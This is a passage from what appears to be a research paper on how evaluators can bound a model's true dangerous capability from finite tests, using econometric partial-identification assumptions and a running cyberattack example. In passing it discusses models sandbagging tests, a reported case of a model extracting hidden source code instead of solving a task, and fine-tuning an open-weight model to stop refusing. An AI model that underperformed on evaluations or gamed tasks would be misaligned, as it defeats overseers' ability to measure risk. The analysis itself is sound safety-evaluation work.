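The rule an evaluator should use depends on whether the actor can recognise a correct answer. A criminal group breaking into a server can tell when it has succeeded, so it can keep trying until it does. Somebody who asks for a chemical procedure and gets three conflicting answers may have no way to tell which is right. Counting the first success would then credit the model with a result that this person could not obtain, and the measured pass rate would be too high to serve as a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues make a similar point about telling the model when it is right, which they consider most realistic where running code or checking a proof can verify the answer. In a small pilot, they also found that a second language model could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks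 by choosing among the answers.

### When the evaluator spends at least as much as the actor

Since failures carry over to smaller budgets, an evaluator can obtain an upper bound by spending at least as much as the actor. If e₀ ≥ e₁, then

C(e₁) ≤ C(e₀) = p₀ + search shortfall.

Suppose the evaluator reruns all 200 tasks at 100 million tokens, the group's own budget, and the model solves 70 of them, or 35%. If the evaluator knows that the best method at that budget would add at most 10 percentage points, true capability is at most 45%, and the developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold. If the evaluator knows only that the best method would add at most 20 points, the upper bound is 55%, and the developer can't draw that conclusion. If the evaluator knows nothing about how much the best method would add, the upper bound is still 100%.

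The full argument needs four premises:

1. Effort has an order, so that one can compare the evaluator's resources with the actor's.
2. The evaluator's effort is at least as great as the actor's.
3. The evaluator searched well, so that its method came within a known distance d of the best one available.
4. The model cooperated and did not hold back during the test.

If all four hold, C(e₁) ≤ p₀ + d. The third includes the fourth, because sandbagging adds to the search shortfall, but stating the fourth separately is useful because the evidence for a good search usually concerns the people who did it, such as their skills and the time they had. A skilled team may still get a low score from a model that recognises the test and underperforms, and that model might later cooperate with a criminal.

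The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has requirements that correspond to most of these premises. Companies that sign it must match the elicitation capabilities of misuse actors and minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their evaluation teams also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for evaluating most risks.

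Twenty days may be short compared with the time a serious attacker could put in. If the code's outside group of ten cybersecurity professionals worked for three months, or about 60 working days, that would be 600 person-days, and an evaluator with 20 days would need 30 people to match it. The code describes this group for a different purpose, but an actor trying to elicit a dangerous capability could be just as well staffed.

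Outsiders can check the comparison only if the developer states what it assumes about the actor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, gave one company 75% for its argument that its elicitation matches the efforts of potential threat actors. The company's policy ties its elicitation resources to those available to the actors in each threat scenario. The reviewers wanted more detail on what those resources are and how much computing power the company uses for fine-tuning.

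### Letting a red team stand in for the attackers

Clymer's essay for Redwood Research supports the premises about effort and search by comparing the red team with the attackers it represents. The red team must be at least as dangerous as those attackers, and the essay's 100 contractors are probably at least as dangerous as all likely lone-wolf terrorists combined. New techniques need not invalidate the comparison, because the red team can read the same published research as the terrorists. But repeating the test as techniques improve helps only if the developer can still respond to a worse result, so Clymer also requires that the AI software remain secure on the developer's servers. Once an attacker has a copy of the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model even if a later test reveals the danger.

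This argument requires the red team to find a method at least as good as the one the attackers would find, which need not be the best possible. Attackers have a search shortfall too. Suppose the best method at 100 million tokens would solve 55% of the tasks, the red team finds one that solves 40%, and the criminal group would find one that solves 35%. The red team's 40% is a correct upper limit on what the group would achieve, although C(e₁) is above the threshold. A developer who relies on this comparison is therefore making a claim about what the group probably would get out of the model, rather than what it could. That may be a reasonable basis for a safety decision, but the claim is weaker and fails if the group learns of the better method from somebody else.

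The number of attackers also matters. If 50 separate groups each have a 2% chance of finding a dangerous method that the red team missed, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The red team therefore has to be stronger than all the attackers combined, as in Clymer's example, not just stronger than a typical attacker.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes elicitation as a search for the score a model could likely reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. It considers a conservative policy of putting in more "quality-weighted" effort than such an actor, where the weighting accounts for the skill of the search as well as the amount of effort. Google DeepMind thinks this policy is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. Because there will always be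 another way to improve a model's performance, it sees no clear point at which to stop, and it leaves open how much elicitation is appropriate.

This may be right as a judgement about priorities. A company that tried to outspend a well-funded attacker on every dangerous capability, for every new model, would have fewer people left to build safeguards. But a developer that spends less than the attacker can't get an upper bound from monotone response, and needs a separate assumption about how much the attacker's extra effort would add.

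A larger budget is not enough either if the evaluator uses only simple methods. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budgets, but they deliberately chose simple, general techniques and describe their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. Those budgets may be larger than many attackers would use, but the results still don't put an upper bound on what attackers could achieve with a scaffold built for the task.

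### When two efforts cannot be ranked

Effort has so far meant tokens spent. If it also includes staff time, tools and training, one effort is clearly greater than another only if it is at least as large in every respect. Suppose the evaluator spends 200 million tokens per task and does no fine-tuning, while the criminal group can spend 100 million tokens and also fine-tune the model on 5,000 worked solutions. Neither effort is greater, so even if the evaluator had found the best method within its limits, its failures would give no information about the fine-tuned model, and the upper bound for the group would be 100%.

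The evaluator's final score would not be a lower bound for the group either, because some successes may have taken more than 100 million tokens. The part of the evaluator's curve up to 100 million tokens would still give a lower bound. Manski's paper allows for such cases with a weaker assumption, semi-monotone response, which applies only to pairs of treatments with a clear order.

An evaluator who worries about several actors has to match the largest amount of each resource that any of them has. Suppose one group can use 100 million tokens per task and 10 days of staff time, and another can use 20 million tokens and 200 days. A single test that covers both needs 100 million tokens per task and 200 days, which is more than either group could manage.

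Two evaluators can spend the same number of tokens in different ways, with neither clearly making more effort. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten independent runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the ten shorter runs raised the average solve rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the average rose by only 3 percentage points, and the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because they come from only twelve problems. Still, an evaluator who tries only long runs or only short runs could fall well short of a model's true capability on some kinds of task.

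Measuring effort in money would put all kinds of effort on one scale. C(e) would then be the best result that any mix of tokens, staff and training could achieve for a given sum. But the evaluator would have tried only some of these mixes. If it spent 100,000 euros on tokens when fine-tuning would have raised the pass rate further, the difference would become part of its search shortfall, and the argument would depend more on the premise that the search was good. Prices also differ between actors. A criminal group that runs the model on stolen computers pays almost nothing for tokens, so an evaluator who matched the group's spending in euros could still fall far short of the group's effort.

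## Upper limits taken from stronger models and necessary steps

A developer that cannot put more resources into eliciting a new model's capabilities than every attacker can still bring the upper bound below 100% if it has long experience with a stronger model, or if it knows that the dangerous task includes a step the new model can seldom perform. In either case, it must be able to defend the assumptions that connect this knowledge to the new model.

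### Borrowing a limit from a stronger model

Suppose that model A, the one in the running example, is no more capable than model B. Any upper limit on what the criminal group could get out of B then applies to A as well. If U is an upper bound on a model's true capability at the group's budget of 100 million tokens, then

C_A(e₁) ≤ the lowest U among A and all the models at least as capable as A.

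If the upper bounds are 100% for A, 45% for a stronger model B and 60% for a third model stronger than both, A's true capability is at most 45%.

Economists call a ranking used in this way a monotone instrumental variable. Manski and Pepper (1998), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, introduced the idea, which they published in the journal *Econometrica* in 2000. They assumed that people with higher scores on an aptitude test would earn at least as much on average as people with lower scores, if both groups had the same schooling. If v is the test score and y(t) is the wage after t years of schooling, the assumption is that

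u₂ ≥ u₁ implies E[y(t) | v = u₂] ≥ E[y(t) | v = u₁].

This condition applies to group averages, so it can hold even if some high scorers earn less than some low scorers. For capability tests, it compares two models at the same level of effort, whereas monotone response compares one model at two levels of effort.

The ranking may add little without other information. In the wage data, the worst-case bounds already rose almost steadily with the test score, so Manski and Pepper could narrow them only slightly by looking at higher scorers. The problem is worse for capability tests. Their worst-case upper bound is 100% for every model, so the developer needs an upper limit for B from some other source.

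Manski and Pepper also warn that the lowest of several estimated upper bounds tends to be too low. Suppose three stronger models each have a true upper bound of 45%, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 3 percentage points each. The lowest of the three estimates will average about 42.5%. The error gets worse if a developer searches through many models for a convenient limit.

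### Where the stronger model's limit comes from

One possible source of an upper bound is a long record of expert use. Suppose thousands of security specialists have worked with model B for a year, and nobody has reported a method that solves more than 45% of tasks like those in the test. To treat 45% as an upper bound, the developer has to assume that enough of these people tried such tasks with budgets of at least 100 million tokens, and that B's safeguards did not stop them. It also has to assume that nobody will invent a much better method later.

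The developer must also assume that it would have heard about a success, but criminals have good reason to keep quiet. If each group that got B past 50% independently had a one in five chance of becoming known, the probability that five such groups would all remain unknown is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

OpenAI relied on a comparison with a stronger model when it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can download this model's weights and train it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, to answer biology questions using a web browser, and to solve computer security challenges. They then compared it with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold.

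On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally well on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

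The scores make it plausible that gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, but the argument holds only if the same effort limit applies to both models. Wallace and colleagues tested a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an adversary could achieve by getting around o3's safeguards or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. An attacker who downloads gpt-oss can also fine-tune it. Even if o3 is the stronger model at every level of effort, a limit on o3 without fine-tuning does not limit what gpt-oss could do with fine-tuning.

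### Whether newer models are stronger

Developers often rank models by generation, and there is good evidence that newer models are usually stronger on average. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two runs. Later generations unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks and solved the unlocked tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench. These comparisons used one simple scaffold per benchmark, so they are more direct evidence for ranking models by measured pass rate than by true capability.

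A newer model can also do worse overall. *AutoLab* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. Three of the newer models made modest gains, but Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.09 lower than Qwen 3.5 Plus on average over three attempts, and its scores on several kinds of task fell to zero or nearly zero. A mismatch between the model and the scaffold might explain these drops, in which case Qwen 3.6 Plus could still have the higher true capability. But a developer can't assume that a higher version number means a stronger model.

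Reversals on individual tasks are much more common. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. AISI describes this as forthcoming work and does not say how it allowed for chance, which could matter a lot. If two models each have a 50% chance of solving a task and each gets five runs, the newer one will score lower about 38% of the time by chance.

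*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of small open-weight models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The older models solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed, and each successor failed between 10 and 17 of the problems that its predecessor had solved. Random variation between runs can't explain these failures, because each model always chose its most likely next token, which makes its answers reproducible. The failures don't show that the successors had lost the ability to solve the problems, since each model had only one attempt and a different prompt might have worked.

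One model can have a higher average than another even if it does worse on many individual tasks. Suppose that, at the group's budget, the best method for model A would solve 80 of the 200 tasks. The best method for B would fail 40 of those but solve 50 others, for a total of 90. A is better on 20% of the tasks, but its true capability is 40% and B's is 45%, so an upper bound on B's average also applies to A's. On a test made up only of the 40 tasks that A solves and B fails, an upper bound on B's score could not be used as a bound on A's. The developer therefore needs evidence that the ranking holds for the kind of task in its threshold, which a general benchmark may not provide.

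The ranking must also hold at the attacker's budget, and AISI finds that newer models gain more from additional tokens. Suppose the new model A solves 20% of tasks at 10 million tokens and gains 5 points with each doubling of the budget, while the older model B solves 26% and gains 3 points. At 100 million tokens, A would solve about 36.6% and B about 36.0%. B would therefore seem a safe source for an upper bound on A at the evaluator's budget of 10 million tokens, but would not be one at the attacker's budget of 100 million.

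This restricts how often the method can help with the most advanced models. A model with a long record of expert use is usually older, and a new leading model is probably stronger. The method suits small, cheap or open-weight releases that lag behind a well-studied model. A developer unsure of the ranking can add a margin. If A's true capability exceeds B's by no more than 4 percentage points, a 45% upper limit on B implies a 49% upper limit on A, which is just under the developer's threshold.

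### The hardest necessary step

Suppose that each task in the example requires the model to enter one computer on a network, obtain an administrator's password and copy out a secret file. Suppose also that no method within the criminal group's budget could get the model through these steps on more than 70%, 40% and 90% of the tasks respectively. Since the model has to complete every step, it can't solve more tasks than the number on which it obtains the password:

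C(e₁) ≤ min(70%, 40%, 90%) = 40%.

This is below the 50% threshold, and it requires no assumption about how success on one step relates to success on another.

Multiplying the three limits would give 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 25.2%. This product is a valid upper limit only if each limit still holds among the tasks on which the model has completed the earlier steps. That may be false if some networks are easier at every step. For example, the model might complete every step on the 40% of networks with the worst security and enter another 30% without getting any further. It would obtain the password on 57% of the networks it entered, and its overall pass rate would be 40%.

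Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give conditions under which an evaluator can multiply the limits on each step's success probability to get a limit for the whole attack. The model must not be able to skip a step or take another route, and the limit on each step must hold after every possible history, including anything the model has stored in memory. A limit on each step's average success rate is not enough. Suppose that an attack either succeeds at every step, with probability r, or fails at every step. Each step then succeeds with probability r, but a two-step attack also succeeds with probability r, whereas multiplying would give r².

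Retries also raise the chance of completing a step. If a single attempt had a 40% chance of obtaining the password, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The upper limit for a step must therefore cover everything the group could try within its budget.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much an evaluator can conclude when a model fails every test of every step in a task. The evaluator starts the model at each step from a prepared state, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. In their example, the task has four steps and the model fails ten runs at each. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the model's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. These results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts, each a single try at one step, if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but for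 only 10 if the model keeps its progress after a failure.

In the first case, if all four steps have the same success rate, 40 failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 8.8% at this confidence level. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. A run of four can end at 166 different points in 169 attempts, so the chance of at least one such run is at most about 166 × 0.006%, or 1%. A model that keeps its progress doesn't need four successes in a row, so its chance of finishing rises much faster with the number of attempts.

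These calculations assume that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those in a real attack. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the tests do not check it. It could be false if a model that has broken into a network by itself has information about the network that a model starting halfway through lacks.

Under-elicitation can also make the limit on each step too low. If the model passes the password step on 25% of the tasks, a developer who sets the limit at 40% has to argue that better elicitation would add no more than 15 percentage points. If it could add 30, the limit on that step would be 55%, and the bound on the whole task would no longer be below the threshold. Dividing the task still helps, because the developer's staff can concentrate their prompts, tools and fine-tuning on one short skill. But they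 have to work as hard to elicit that skill as they would have on the whole task.

### Routes that nobody foresaw

A step limits the whole task only if the model cannot complete the task without it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call the corresponding condition for tests "proxy task validity", which requires that a model that fails the test task also be unable to perform the dangerous one. An unanticipated route to the dangerous outcome invalidates the argument. In the running example, the model might find an unprotected backup of the secret file and never need the administrator's password.

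If such routes work on a share q of the tasks, the bound becomes

C(e₁) ≤ 40% + q.

With q = 10%, the upper bound is 50% and the developer can no longer give a below-threshold verdict. The developer has no test score for routes it hasn't thought of, so it has to support a limit on q in some other way. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code instead of solving a task as intended, which is a reason not to assume that q is zero.

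Barnett and Thiergart think proxy validity may be defensible for misuse if the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might exploit weaknesses in ways no human would consider.

The gpt-oss study used a version of the necessary-step argument for cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues tested the model in simulated networks where it had to chain several steps together. They treated poor performance as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, but they did not regard success as proof of High capability. Failure at a necessary step limits only what the model could do alone. A criminal group with a skilled member could perform that step itself and leave the rest to the model.

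### From tested tasks to the whole family

The developer's promise covers every task in a family, but the evaluator tests only 200 of them. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a finite test can support a claim about the whole family. Average performance is the easier case, because an evaluator that draws tasks at random from the family can estimate a model's average pass rate without knowing anything about how the model works.

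The same is possible for several environments at once, such as the networks of banks, hospitals and power companies. If the m environments have nothing in common, the number of tests needed for accuracy ε can grow in proportion to m/ε². If they overlap, the evaluator can draw one pool of test items and weight the results differently for each environment. The required number then grows no faster than

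(1 + V) × log(m) / ε²,

for a fixed level of confidence. Here V, the chi-squared radius, measures how poorly the best single pool represents the environment it fits worst.

Claims without exceptions are much harder to establish. Wu and colleagues consider a program that answers yes or no to every string of n binary digits, and an evaluator who wants to count the yes answers. With 40 digits, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Suppose the program answers yes only on a block of 2,001 consecutive inputs at a random position. An evaluator who tries 137 million inputs has at most a one in four chance of finding a yes. If the evaluator finds none, the results are the same as for a program that always answers no. Wu and colleagues prove that this difficulty remains even when the evaluator knows the program is fairly simple and can choose each input based on earlier answers.

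An upper bound on true capability has to hold for every elicitation method within the budget, including those the evaluator has not tried.

Finite tests can sometimes support a universal claim if the possible programs have enough structure. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen set of digits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will almost certainly identify the wrong one. An evaluator would need a similar link between the methods it has tried and those it has not, such as a limit on how much further effort can add. Wu and colleagues also assume that the evaluator knows the full family of tasks in advance. This assumption fails when an attacker can find a route the evaluator missed.

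## Assuming that returns to further elicitation are capped or diminishing

A developer that has no stronger model to take a limit from, and knows of no step that would stop the new model, can still assume a maximum for the elicitation gap. It can also assume that the capability curve will not rise much faster beyond the evaluator's budget than it did within it. Economists developed such assumptions to study wages and laws, and applying them to capability curves is new here. In the running example, they give upper bounds ranging from 36.6% to 100% from the same test results.

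### A fixed cap on the gap

Suppose the developer assumes that the elicitation gap is at most G percentage points. Then

C(e₁) ≤ p₀ + G.

If the measured pass rate is 20% and the threshold is 50%, the developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold as long as G is under 30 percentage points.

Manski and Pepper made assumptions of this form in a 2018 study of American right-to-carry gun laws. Researchers often estimate a law's effect by comparing how an outcome changed in places that passed it with how it changed elsewhere. This comparison gives the exact effect only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. As Rambachan and Roth (2022) explain in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, Manski and Pepper instead let the trends differ by up to a stated amount, which gave a range of possible effects. They chose the amount based on how far the trends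 had diverged before the laws took effect.

For a model that scored 20%, however, assuming a gap of less than 30 points is the same as assuming the verdict, so a reader who doubts the verdict has no reason to accept the cap. Stating the cap is still useful because critics can dispute a specific number, and the developer knows to look for evidence of how much earlier teams gained when they improved on a first test. A 30-point cap would have been far too low for GPT-4 Turbo, which gained 66 points from a new scaffold.

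A cap in percentage points is also hard to transfer from one test to another. If a model scores 90% on one test, its gap can't exceed 10 points, however poor the elicitation was. A developer who found small gaps in several such cases would learn little from them about the gap for a model that scored 20%.

### Diminishing returns in tokens

Economists often assume that a response curve is concave, meaning that each extra unit of an input adds no more than the one before. Manski combined concavity with monotone response in the same 1997 paper, and Okumura and Usui (2014) restate the resulting bounds in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*. If the outcome can't be negative and the researcher has a single observation, the upper bound at a higher treatment level lies on a straight line from the origin through that observation. The model solved 20% of the tasks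 with 10 million tokens, or 2 percentage points per million, so this line reaches 200% at 100 million.

The evaluator can improve on this because it has more than one point on the curve. If f is concave and a < b < t, then

[f(t) − f(b)] / (t − b) ≤ [f(b) − f(a)] / (b − a).

The curve therefore can't rise above the straight line through the last two measurements. Okumura and Usui also extend lines through pairs of observed points. Each person in their wage data has only one level of schooling, so they must also assume monotone treatment selection to compare people with different amounts of schooling. With both assumptions, their upper bounds on the returns to schooling were 14% to 28% of those from concave and monotone response alone. An evaluator who records how many tokens the model had used at each success sees the same 200 tasks at every budget, so they can extend the line without assuming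 anything about selection.

In the running example, assuming concavity in tokens still does not lower the upper bound. The pass rate rose from 15% to 20% between 5 and 10 million tokens, or 1 point per million. At that rate, another 90 million tokens would take it to 110%, which is above the 100% maximum. The assumption would lower the bound for an adversary with a smaller budget, because the extrapolated pass rate stays below 50% until 40 million tokens.

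Manski's version requires the response to be concave for every member of the population. A single run on a right-or-wrong task can't satisfy this, because the score stays at zero until the model succeeds, then jumps to one. The evaluator has to instead assume that the average over all tasks is concave, which is enough for the calculation.

### Diminishing returns per doubling

The roughly equal gains per doubling in AISI's cyber tests might lead a developer to assume that later doublings add no more than earlier ones, which makes the pass rate concave in the logarithm of tokens. The criminal group's budget is log₂(10), or about 3.32, doublings above the evaluator's. The last observed doubling added 5 points, so the upper bound is

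20% + 3.32 × 5% = 36.6%.

This is comfortably under the threshold, and the bound would not reach 50% until 640 million tokens.

The new assumption is stronger than concavity in tokens. To see this, write the curve as f(t) = g(x), where x = ln t. Differentiating twice gives

f″(t) = [g″(x) − g′(x)] / t².

If the curve never falls and is concave in log tokens, then g′ is at least zero and g″ is at most zero. The right-hand side is therefore zero or negative, so the curve is also concave in tokens. But a curve can be concave in tokens without being concave in log tokens. For example, a curve that gains exactly 1 point per million tokens is a straight line, which counts as concave in tokens, but each doubling of tokens adds twice as many points as the one before.

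The gain from doubling the token budget is the share of tasks that the model first solves within that doubling. Between 5 and 10 million tokens, the model solved 10 new tasks. The developer assumes it would solve at most 10 more between 10 and 20 million, and no more than that in any later doubling. But the model has failed 160 tasks, and many of them may need only slightly more than the 10 million tokens at which the evaluator stopped.

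### Why a low score can start to rise faster

Many kinds of growth follow an S-shaped curve, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears a ceiling. If the pass rate is logistic in log tokens, it can be written as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where k controls the steepness and m is the log budget at which the model solves half of the tasks. The second derivative is

p″(x) = k² × p × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p).

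This is positive when p is below 50%, so the curve is convex there and each doubling adds more than the last. The gains shrink only after the pass rate exceeds 50%. A developer who wants to show that a model is below a 50% threshold always starts from a score under 50%, where the assumption of diminishing returns per doubling would not hold.

The results in the running example are compatible with such a curve. A logistic curve through 15% at 5 million tokens and 20% at 10 million continues to about 26%, 33% and 42% at 20, 40 and 80 million. At 2.5 million it gives 11%, while the evaluator measured 10%, a difference of about two tasks. The evaluator couldn't tell from these results whether the gains would stay at 5 points per doubling or rise to 8.

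There is some evidence that AI agents do follow S-shaped curves. ByteDance's Seed research group reports in *EdgeBench* (2026) how five models progressed on 134 long tasks, including software engineering, scientific problems and games, during 12-hour runs. The average of each model's best score so far closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the model reaches half of it and β controls the steepness. Across these runs and some longer ones, the typical error was 0.39 points on a 100-point scale. A curve with equal gains per doubling had an error of 0.72, although it also had one parameter fewer to adjust. An S-curve with a ceiling below 100% stops accelerating earlier. If the model could never exceed 60%, for example, the gains per doubling would begin to shrink at 30%.

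These curves show average scores over elapsed time, so they are only indirect evidence about pass rates and tokens. The Seed group also fitted curves to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the remaining 5.5 with a typical error of less than 1 point. This is encouraging, but the forecast covers less than one doubling, and the criminal group is more than three doublings away. Individual tasks were much less regular than the average. Some had long plateaus followed by sudden breakthroughs, and the curve fitted better as the group averaged over more tasks. A developer whose test contains few tasks, or many tasks of the same kind, should expect a more erratic curve.

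### Diminishing returns on the log-odds scale

A developer who wants to allow for an S-curve can instead assume diminishing returns in the log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a pass rate p. A pass rate of 20%, for example, has log-odds of ln(1/4) = −1.386. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is a straight line on this scale, so this assumption allows the pass rate to accelerate as much as it does on that curve, but no more.

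At the evaluator's three budgets the log-odds are −2.197, −1.735 and −1.386. The first doubling added 0.463 and the second 0.348. If later doublings add no more than the second did, the log-odds at 100 million tokens are at most

−1.386 + 3.32 × 0.348 = −0.229,

which corresponds to a pass rate of 44.3%. This is higher than 36.6% because the assumption is weaker. Below 50%, any rising curve that is concave in log tokens is also concave on the log-odds scale, but the reverse need not hold. Above 50%, concavity on the log-odds scale is the stronger assumption.

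A more cautious developer might extend the steeper slope of the first doubling. This requires only that no later doubling add more to the log-odds than the largest gain observed, so returns need not diminish. The upper bound is then about 54%, and the verdict fails. The difference between the two slopes comes from about four tasks. If the model had solved 44 tasks at 10 million tokens instead of 40, both doublings would have added the same amount, and the developer would have had only the steeper slope to extend.

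| Assumption beyond 10 million tokens | Upper bound at 100 million | Budget at which the bound reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Concave in tokens | 100% | 40 million |
| Concave in log tokens | 36.6% | 640 million |
| Log-odds concave in log tokens | 44.3% | about 158 million |
| Log-odds gain per doubling no larger than the largest observed | about 54% | about 80 million |

An evaluator could try to choose a scale by hiding the last measurement and predicting it from the earlier ones. From the results at 2.5 and 5 million tokens, assuming equal gains in the pass rate per doubling of tokens predicts 20% at 10 million, and assuming equal gains in the log-odds predicts 21.9%. Both are close to the measured 20%, so this test does little to help choose between the scales. At 100 million tokens, the two forecasts are 36.6% and 56.6%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

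Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, give evidence both for and against diminishing returns. They followed four AI agents on 14 open-ended tasks, such as speeding up programs, with up to 100 million tokens per session. They converted the scores into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Independent attempts are a natural baseline. If one person keeps the best of n attempts and another the best of m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first wins with odds of n to m. Making ten times as many attempts is therefore worth exactly 400 points.

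At small token budgets, several agents gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens. Their rate of improvement rose to a peak and then declined, and in the combined results all four agents were below the reference rate at the largest budgets. An evaluator could reasonably assume diminishing returns only after passing the peak, and where it fell varied between agents and tasks. Elo ratings compare the quality of two solutions, so a gain in Elo doesn't translate directly into the odds of passing a task.

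On right-or-wrong tasks, repeated attempts alone can violate both kinds of diminishing returns per doubling. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving any task in one attempt of 2.5 million tokens, and attempts are independent. Its pass rate would be 2% after one attempt, 4.0% after two and 7.8% after four, which together use 10 million tokens. Concavity in log tokens would cap the pass rate at 20.4% for 100 million tokens, and concavity on the log-odds scale would cap it at 47.4%. Yet 100 million tokens allow 40 attempts, which would solve 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55.4%, of the tasks.

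The pass rate accelerates so much in this example because every task is equally hard. If the tasks vary in difficulty, the model solves the easy ones early and the gains are more spread out. The slower rise in the running example, from 10% to 20% with four times the tokens, suggests that the tasks solved so far varied in difficulty. But the 160 failures could still include a large group of equally hard tasks.

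### Limiting growth relative to past gains

Rambachan and Roth provide a way to allow for some acceleration without choosing a particular curve. In their setting, the difference in trends between two groups may change after a policy by at most M times its largest change between consecutive periods before the policy. For a capability curve, the equivalent assumption is that each doubling beyond the evaluator's budget adds at most M times the largest gain from any observed doubling:

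upper bound = 20% + 3.32 × M × 5%.

With M = 1, the bound is 36.6%, the same as for concavity in log tokens, because the two observed gains were equal. It rises to 44.9% with M = 1.5 and 53.2% with M = 2. The developer can conclude that the model is below the threshold as long as M is less than about 1.8, which allows gains of up to 9 points per doubling.

The software package *HonestDiD*, which implements Rambachan and Roth's methods, uses the term "breakdown value" for the largest M at which a conclusion still holds. In its worked example, on the expansion of Medicaid (the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes), the estimated increase in insurance coverage remains statistically significant until M is close to 2. Readers who disagree about M can use the breakdown value to see whether their disagreement affects the conclusion.

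A breakdown value of 1.8 isn't very reassuring for the capability test. The logistic curve through the last two measurements gains up to about 8.5 points per doubling before 100 million tokens, which already requires M = 1.7. Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods after the policy as before it. The evaluator has observed two doublings and wants to extrapolate over more than three, so the argument for M = 1 is weaker here.

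Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The identification power of smoothness assumptions in models with counterfactual outcomes*, limit the rate of change directly. They assume that the average outcome changes by at most b for each unit of treatment. If the unit is one doubling of the token budget, then

upper bound = 20% + 3.32 × b.

The verdict holds while b is less than about 9 points. This is the same limit as M = 1.8, but the developer would have to justify b without referring to the curve's earlier gains. Kim and colleagues point out that b sometimes has an obvious value. A factory, for instance, can't turn one extra tonne of raw material into more than one extra tonne of product. Capability tests have no such physical limit, because a single doubling may be just enough for the model to finish many tasks at once. Where b has no obvious value, Kim and colleagues consider the choice partly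 subjective and show how to report results for a range of values.

Rambachan and Roth also consider limits on how quickly the slope can change. Suppose each doubling may add at most 1 point more than the one before. The next three doublings could then add 6, 7 and 8 points, and the remaining third of a doubling could add about 3, so the upper bound would be 43.9%. If each doubling could add up to 2 points more than the one before, the upper bound would be 51.2%, and the developer could no longer give the verdict.

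They also describe a version in which the permitted change in slope is a multiple of the largest change already observed. This would be dangerous in the running example because both observed gains are 5 points, so the observed change is zero, as is any multiple of it. The upper bound would be 36.6% whatever multiple the developer chose, even though the apparent steadiness comes from only two doublings and 200 tasks.

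### Tasks that need a minimum budget

Extrapolating from earlier gains is riskiest when the model hasn't made any. AISI reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones, one of its simulated attacks on a network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who tested only at 2.5, 5 and 10 million tokens would have seen no completions. Assuming concavity in tokens or in log tokens would then put the upper bound at zero for every larger budget. The relative cap would do the same for any value of M, and the log-odds of a zero pass rate are undefined. A fixed cap G or a directly chosen limit b would have allowed for some success.

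Evaluators can detect progress earlier by giving partial credit. McFadyen and colleagues scored The Last Ones on 32 milestones, with a cap of 100 million tokens. If a model reaches more milestones as its budget grows, the evaluator knows that its performance is still improving, even if it never finishes. The developer would need a further argument to infer a limit on completed attacks from the number of milestones reached, because a model might pass the last few quickly once it had overcome a difficult one.

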